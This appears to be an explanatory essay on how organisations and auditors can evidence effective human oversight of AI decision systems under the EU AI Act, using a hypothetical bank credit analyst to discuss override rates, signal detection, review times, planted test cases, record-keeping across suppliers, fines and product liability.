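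AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a larger study in which 572 clinicians in 13 US states reviewed nine short descriptions of hospital patients. Systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate. The researchers also examined whether image-based explanations of the AI's output would help, because regulators had recommended explanations with little data to show that they work.

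In the EU Joint Research Centre's experiments with 1,400 professionals, participants followed a system built to reduce discrimination no more often than one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests first. Some of them may have thought hard about every case. A bank could therefore have perfect evidence that its analyst used her judgment even if that judgment was unfair.

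In 2022 Ben Green surveyed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people often cannot do what these policies ask. Researchers have since looked for ways to improve oversight and to measure whether it works. Wang and colleagues proposed hiding the AI's output where it is most likely to mislead, and projected from their data that this would reduce automation bias by 41.7%.

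Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) took up the same idea in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. They were particularly concerned about predictions that are less accurate for certain groups of patients, because clinicians who over-rely on them can reinforce the bias.

If the bank hid some of its scores in this way, it would have to record whether Keller, its credit analyst, had seen a score before she decided. The cases without a score would also be useful evidence, because the machine could not have influenced her. The bank could hide the score in a random 5% of applications and compare her decisions there with the rest. If she refused far fewer applicants when she had no score, the bank would know that the score strongly affected her decisions, but not whether it made them better or worse.

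Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to perform better than either would alone. An approval log does not measure any of these.

### Why override rates mislead

An override rate is easy to calculate from a log, but two very different reviewers can have the same one. Suppose the bank's scoring system makes 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse a loan, and 50 are wrong. Keller overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 19 of the right ones. Her colleague Brandt overrides 59 recommendations at random. Both have an override rate of 5.9%.

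Signal detection theory separates the two. Psychologists use it to measure how well people tell a signal from noise. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. Choosing at random, Brandt would on average override about 3 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 56 of the 950 right ones.

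A measure called d-prime combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive, and lower ones become negative. For Keller, d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.02) ≈ 0.842 − (−2.054) ≈ 2.90. Brandt's two rates are equal, so his d′ is 0, which means he cannot tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

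| | Keller | Brandt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 40 of 50 | About 3 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 19 of 950 | About 56 of 950 |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 5.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5.9% |
| d′ | 2.90 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 29 | About 103 |

With no reviewer, the bank would make 50 wrong decisions. With Keller, it makes 29: the 10 errors she missed and the 19 she introduced. With Brandt, it makes about 100, so it would be better off without him. An inspector who saw only the override rates would think Keller and Brandt were equally good.

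The override rate also changes for reasons unrelated to skill. If Keller overrode a recommendation only when she was very sure, she might catch 30 of the wrong ones and reverse 4 of the right ones. Her d′ would still be about 2.9, but her override rate would fall to 3.4%. If the provider instead improved the system so that only 10 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong, Keller would override about 28 at her original hit and false-alarm rates, less than half as many as before. A manager who expected her to keep overriding 5% would be pushing her to reverse good recommendations.

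The same problem affects approvals of an AI agent's requests for permission. If a user approves 95 of every 100 requests, the agent may be making sensible requests, or the user may be approving almost anything. The approval rate does not show which is true without an independent check of which requests deserved approval.

Such a check is hard to do in lending because the bank learns whether the customers it approves repay their loans, but not whether those it refuses would have. The bank can ask another analyst to decide a sample of cases again without seeing the score or Keller's decision, but when the two analysts disagree, either could be wrong. The bank can avoid this problem by planting recommendations it already knows are wrong.

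### Checklists and tests

The AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify how an auditor should check for it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick off. Examples include whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to overtrust AI, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and fit the way auditors already work. But the bank could tick all three items even with Brandt as the overseer. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, since it could also cover every skill the overseer needs and the maximum shift length.

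In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare different arrangements, such as two ways of explaining a credit score. These tests give direct evidence of whether oversight works, but they require people who know how to run them, and the results may not apply in other settings. The bank might have to repeat its test after a software update or when Keller leaves. Smaller companies would find this particularly difficult.

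Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist result is not clear enough. But a checklist result can be clear and wrong. Cigna's process would have passed an item requiring a doctor to sign each denial. It would be safer to choose when to test based on how many decisions pass through the system and how much harm a missed error could do.

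They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations can always justify their choice afterwards as the best possible. The bank can partly guard against this by writing down the pass mark before the test. If it decides in January that its analysts must catch at least 70% of planted errors, it can't easily call 45% a good result in March.

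Researchers who turn the Act into practical checks still tend to test the software but rely on procedures for the people overseeing it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controls, such as governance and documentation, from tests, which produce empirical evidence. It classifies all seven of its checks for human agency and oversight as controls, but five of its seven checks for technical robustness as tests. One of the oversight checks asks whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary, which an auditor could test. The list is not meant to be exhaustive, so adding such a test would fit its purpose.

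### Review times

Review times are most informative when they are too short for the reviewer to have read the file. If Keller confirms a refusal four seconds after opening a ten-page file, she has not read it. A long time proves much less, because she may have left the file open while she answered the phone. A short review can still involve judgment, because an experienced analyst may need only a few seconds to see that an applicant has left out her income.

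A minimum time is easy to game. If the bank requires 60 seconds per file, Keller can open ten files, wait a minute and approve them all. The log would show ten reviews of at least 60 seconds each, although she spent six seconds per file on average. The bank could detect this by checking whether reviews overlap or whether suspiciously many end just after the minimum.

A more useful check is whether Keller spends longer on harder cases, such as scores close to the cut-off. Someone who takes the same time over every application is probably not responding much to what is in it. This pattern is harder to fake than a minimum review time, though she could still learn to pause on the harder files.

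The bank's targets also affect the figures. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. If the bank similarly praised its fastest analysts, short review times would be evidence of a problem with its management as much as with Keller.

### Written reasons

A reviewer's written reason is better evidence of judgment when it includes a fact that the recommendation left out. On a loan application, "Score too low" repeats the machine's conclusion, while "Repayments affordable only with overtime, which the employer has not confirmed" suggests that someone opened the payslip. An auditor can also check that reason against the payslip.

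Reviewers under pressure can paste the same reason into every file. An auditor could test for this by removing the names from ten files and their ten reasons, then trying to match them. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. If the auditor gets eight right, the reasons at least depend on the files.

But a reviewer can also click "confirm" and then have a language model write a plausible, specific reason. That reason would pass the matching test and might read better than her own. The bank could reasonably check by asking her in person about a few decisions from the past day or two. After a month, even a careful analyst would have forgotten most of her cases.

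The bank could also have Keller record a provisional decision before the score appears. The score cannot have influenced that decision, and the log will record whether she changes it afterwards. This takes longer, and she might decide carelessly at first because she knows she can correct it. Doing this for a random share of applications would probably be enough.

### Planted test cases

With planted cases, the bank measures Keller's hit rate directly by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong into her queue and counting how many she overrides. The bank also has to count how many correct recommendations she overrides, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

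Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a design that an organisation could adapt. Nine radiologists each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. The two rounds were at least four weeks apart so that the radiologists would be less likely to remember the scans. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. The researchers recorded the radiologists' ratings, their recommendations for follow-up and how long they took.

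A test with errors in half of the cases is efficient, but it may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in daily work. Keller normally sees one wrong recommendation in 20, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The bank would get a more realistic result by planting a few errors a week among her ordinary cases, although it would need longer to collect enough of them.

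A test with few planted errors gives an imprecise estimate of a reviewer's hit rate. If Keller catches 16 of 20, her hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If she catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. A bank with a pass mark of 70% could not be confident that she had reached it if she caught 16 of 20.

An organisation that wants a good result can plant errors that are easy to spot, such as an applicant aged 200. Analysts can also learn to recognise the planted files, perhaps because the invented customers all have new account numbers, and warn one another. If the bank announces a test week, analysts will be more careful that week. It would help if someone outside the lending department chose the cases, preferably from errors the system has really made, and planted them throughout the year. The bank must also keep the planted cases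 out of its live systems, so that nobody receives a letter because an analyst missed a planted error.

Unfair recommendations are harder to plant than factual mistakes. Everyone can agree that a file contains another customer's debts, but Langer and colleagues point out that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so experts may disagree about whether Keller should have overridden a particular recommendation. The bank could plant pairs of applications identical except for the applicant's sex and check whether Keller treats them alike. This would detect only one form of discrimination, but a fairly important one.

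### What many cases add to one record

Test results can change how much a single approval counts as evidence. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, 5% were wrong before review. Keller and Brandt each let 941 stand, but 10 of Keller's were wrong (about 1.1%), compared with about 47 of Brandt's (5%). Their log entries could be identical except for the name. Even so, an applicant who learns that Keller confirmed her refusal has some reason to trust it, while confirmation by Brandt gives her no more reason to trust it than if nobody had reviewed it.

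The design documentation cannot provide these figures, because it describes how reviewers should work and is written before anyone has measured how they actually work. But it helps the bank decide what to test. For example, if the provider's instructions include a warning that the system misreads self-employment income, the planted cases should include some self-employed applicants.

The bank still needs the individual record to apply the test results to a particular applicant. Without it, nobody knows whether Keller, Brandt or anyone else reviewed that applicant's case. The record also shows whether Keller worked under the conditions in which the bank tested her. If she had three minutes per file during the test but confirmed this refusal in four seconds, her 80% hit rate is very weak evidence of how well she reviewed it.

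## What happens when the evidence is missing or held by someone else?

EU law does not automatically treat a missing record as proof that nobody oversaw a decision. Authorities can fine a company that deletes logs it had to keep, and in some cases courts can rule against a defendant on a point because it refused to produce evidence, but these rules give little help to someone who was refused a loan. When another company holds the evidence, the AI Act lets authorities demand much of it, but a bank has to rely mainly on its contracts to get it.

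### Who holds what

Suppose the software company behind the bank's scoring system licenses a language model from a developer to read payslips and bank statements, and runs the system on rented cloud servers. The bank, the software company, the model developer and the cloud host may then each hold evidence about one refusal.

| Company | What it probably holds | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
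| Model developer | The language model's versions and test results | The score, the refusal and anything about the bank's analyst |
| Software company (provider) | Technical documentation, scoring model versions and the system's logs | The analyst's working hours and powers |
| Bank (deployer) | The application, the score, the letter, duty rosters and the history of who could reverse what | The language model's version and the figures it read from the payslip |
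| Cloud host | Server records and backups | Any knowledge of what those records mean |

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov, published by IAPP in November 2026, argues that EU law is getting better at settling which organisation has the legal duty. But the organisation that must explain a decision "often does not hold the evidence it needs". Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log only the inputs and outputs, not the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. The service's owner may also update the model, so a system that a bank tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

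This can make it much harder for the bank to explain a score. If the language model read a monthly income of €2,100 as €1,200, the bank might see only an unusually low score. To find the mistake, it would need the figure the model extracted, which the software company may have, and perhaps the model version, which might be known only to the developer.

The bank has a much weaker excuse for not knowing who reviewed the refusal, because it employs Keller, decides which refusals she may reverse and sets the time the letters leave. The main exception is her review screen. If the software company hosts it, the record of what she saw and clicked is on somebody else's servers.

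### What contracts can and cannot fix

The AI Act already requires one contract in this chain. The software company and the model developer must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the developer will provide so that the software company can meet its duties under the Act. The European Union's 2026 amendment added fines for breaching this rule. The rule exempts suppliers who offer tools or components to the public under an open-source licence, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

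This agreement is meant to help the software company comply, so it may not cover what the bank needs to answer an applicant. The Act requires the software company to give the bank information about the system, but it doesn't require the two to have a contract covering evidence about individual refusals.

The bank would have a stronger claim to information if it substantially modified the system or put its own name on it. It would then count as the provider, and the software company would have to give it technical documentation, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. But the bank would also take on all the provider's duties, so it would be unlikely to do this just to get the documents.

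The bank can negotiate better terms, such as requiring the software company to record the model version and extracted figures for each application, keep these records for several years, and hand over a copy when the contract ends. It could also ask for a warning before each update. The software company would need matching promises from the developer and the host, because the bank has no contract with either. A small bank may struggle to get all this from a large supplier.

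A contract cannot recover information that nobody recorded, and it does not release the bank from its duties to the applicant or the authorities. If the software company loses the logs, the bank may be able to claim compensation from it, but the applicant still has no explanation.

Compensation may also be too small when failures are hard to prove. Bauer models a supplier that promises human backup for an AI system and pledges to pay if it fails. The client can collect only when it can establish the failure, so to be fully compensated on average it needs a payment of at least

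L = v ÷ θ

Here v is the client's loss and θ is the probability of establishing the failure. If a failed review costs the bank €100,000 and it can prove half of such failures, the payment has to be €200,000. A court that limits the clause to actual loss would enforce only €100,000. Better records that raised θ to 0.9 would reduce the required payment to about €111,000. English courts can enforce a higher payment if it protects a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining professional capability as such an interest.

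### Who can demand the records

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, sets out who can ask for what.

| Who asks | Whom they ask | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Provider | Documentation, the data used to develop the system, logs under the provider's control and, as a last resort, source code |
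| Market surveillance authority | Deployer | Documents and data relevant to compliance |
| Body protecting fundamental rights | Market surveillance authority | Information and documents that exist because of the Act, if the body needs them for its work |
| Deployer | Provider | Information about the system, but no express right to the provider's logs |

A market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act. For a bank's credit scoring, this is normally the financial supervisor, which already inspects banks and knows how they keep records. An authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

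An equality body that suspects discrimination has to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or the bank where necessary. If the documents don't settle the matter, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The 2026 amendment introduced this indirect route, but its preamble states that such bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

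The Act also limits which logs will be available to request, because providers and deployers must keep them only "to the extent such logs are under their control". It does not define control. If the software company can retrieve and delete logs on the cloud host's servers, it probably controls them. The duty to keep the high-risk system's logs does not apply to the model developer, even for records that only the developer can reach, because it supplies a component and is not the provider of the scoring system.

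Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market, while the minimum for logs is six months. Banks have to keep logs under financial services law, but an employer that rejects a job applicant in March may be able to delete the log in September. Years later, an inspector could still read how people were meant to oversee the recruitment system, but might find nothing about that applicant.

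The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to retain data. Its new powers, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares to those of European competition regulators, include penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches. But the Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The bank's system is neither, because the software company licenses its model from someone else.

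None of these powers gives the applicant a right to see the records. She can complain to the authority, but it must protect trade secrets and delete the data it collects once it no longer needs them.

### The fines

A provider that breaches its main duties, which include making effective oversight possible and keeping logs, faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Deployers face the same maximum if they breach Article 26, for example by assigning no competent reviewer or deleting logs too early. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the two limits would be €60 million and €20 million.

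For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps". The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. If the software company has 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million, the amendment cut its maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties from €15 million to €3 million.

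Authorities must also consider the harm, whether the company was negligent and how well it cooperated, so actual fines may be far lower than the maximum. Each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies. The EU's list of maximum fines does not include the right to an explanation, so national law largely determines the penalty for ignoring an applicant's request for one.

A bank that left its reviewer's post empty would take a bad risk by claiming that the reviewer was there. The maximum fine for misleading the authority is lower than the one for the breach, but the authority could impose both if it found out. A bank that truthfully says it kept no record of the reviewer's work, however, hasn't misled the authority. The fine for misleading the authority therefore deters a bank from inventing a review much more than from failing to record one.

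### Missing evidence in court

The European Parliament and Council's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives courts stronger tools. It covers products, including software, that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026.

Suppose a hospital buys software in 2029 that recommends drug doses, and a patient suffers kidney damage from an overdose. She sues the manufacturer. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as error reports or tests of the override button. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the software was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut that. Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls the presumption a powerful incentive to cooperate.

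The law firm CMS warns that a manufacturer may instead hand over far more than anyone can read. The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and a court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. CMS points out that independent experts have usually explained such evidence until now, so a manufacturer may have to help explain evidence that will be used against it.

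The software is also presumed defective if the patient shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If the AI Act applied to the software and nobody could override its doses, she would have a good argument.

Her position is weaker if the records never existed. The manufacturer then has nothing to disclose, so the presumption for failing to disclose may not apply. The court must still presume a defect if she faces excessive difficulties in proving one and shows that a defect is likely. The directive gives technical and scientific complexity as examples of such difficulties, and a court might also count missing logs.

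Someone outside the lawsuit may also hold the evidence of oversight. The hospital knows which doctor was on duty and what the doctor saw, but the patient is suing the manufacturer, and the directive's disclosure rules cover only claimants and defendants. The patient may have to rely on national procedural law to get the hospital's records. A record that the doctor approved the dose would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for a third party's mistake. A contract cannot limit that liability either.

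Manufacturers therefore have good reason to keep logs for longer than six months. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation normally expires only after ten years. A manufacturer that has deleted its logs by the time it is sued may have no evidence to rebut a presumption.

Someone refused a loan is unlikely to benefit from any of this. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used for professional purposes. An applicant who has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or loses a flat she wanted to buy, has suffered a purely financial loss. If the refusal led to diagnosed depression, she could try to claim, but would have to connect the illness to a defect in the scoring software. She would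 also normally have to sue the software company, because a bank that only uses the system is not its manufacturer.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have adapted civil procedure to the difficulty of proving claims about AI. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer reports that nothing has replaced it. The applicant has to rely on national law and on data protection law, which requires the bank to be able to show that it acted lawfully.

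### Why some organisations may prefer to record little

Detailed records help a bank if its analysts read the files but expose it if they don't. Cigna's internal figures on review times helped the patients who sued it, but three of those patients lost their claims, partly because no letters linked them to the disputed process. A careless organisation could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to measure how long its reviewers take.

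Authorities could counter this by treating missing records as a sign of carelessness. Suppose 70 of 100 banks review refusals carefully and 30 don't. If all the careful banks can produce records, an authority can infer that the banks without records are careless. But if suppliers have lost the records of 20 careful banks, 50 banks will have no records to produce, and only 30 of them (60%) will be careless. Splitting the evidence between companies therefore gives careless banks a believable excuse.

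That excuse should count for less when the bank could easily have kept the missing record. The bank controls its own duty roster, for example, even if it doesn't control the language model's version history. Receipts signed by the receiving system would also make it harder for either company to blame the other for a lost record of an action.

The AI Act requires a provider to log some information, but mostly about the system. The Act also protects some evidence after a "serious incident", which can include a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, such as discriminatory lending. The provider must investigate the incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This would preserve the scoring software for examination, but not the bank's record of whether Keller opened the application.
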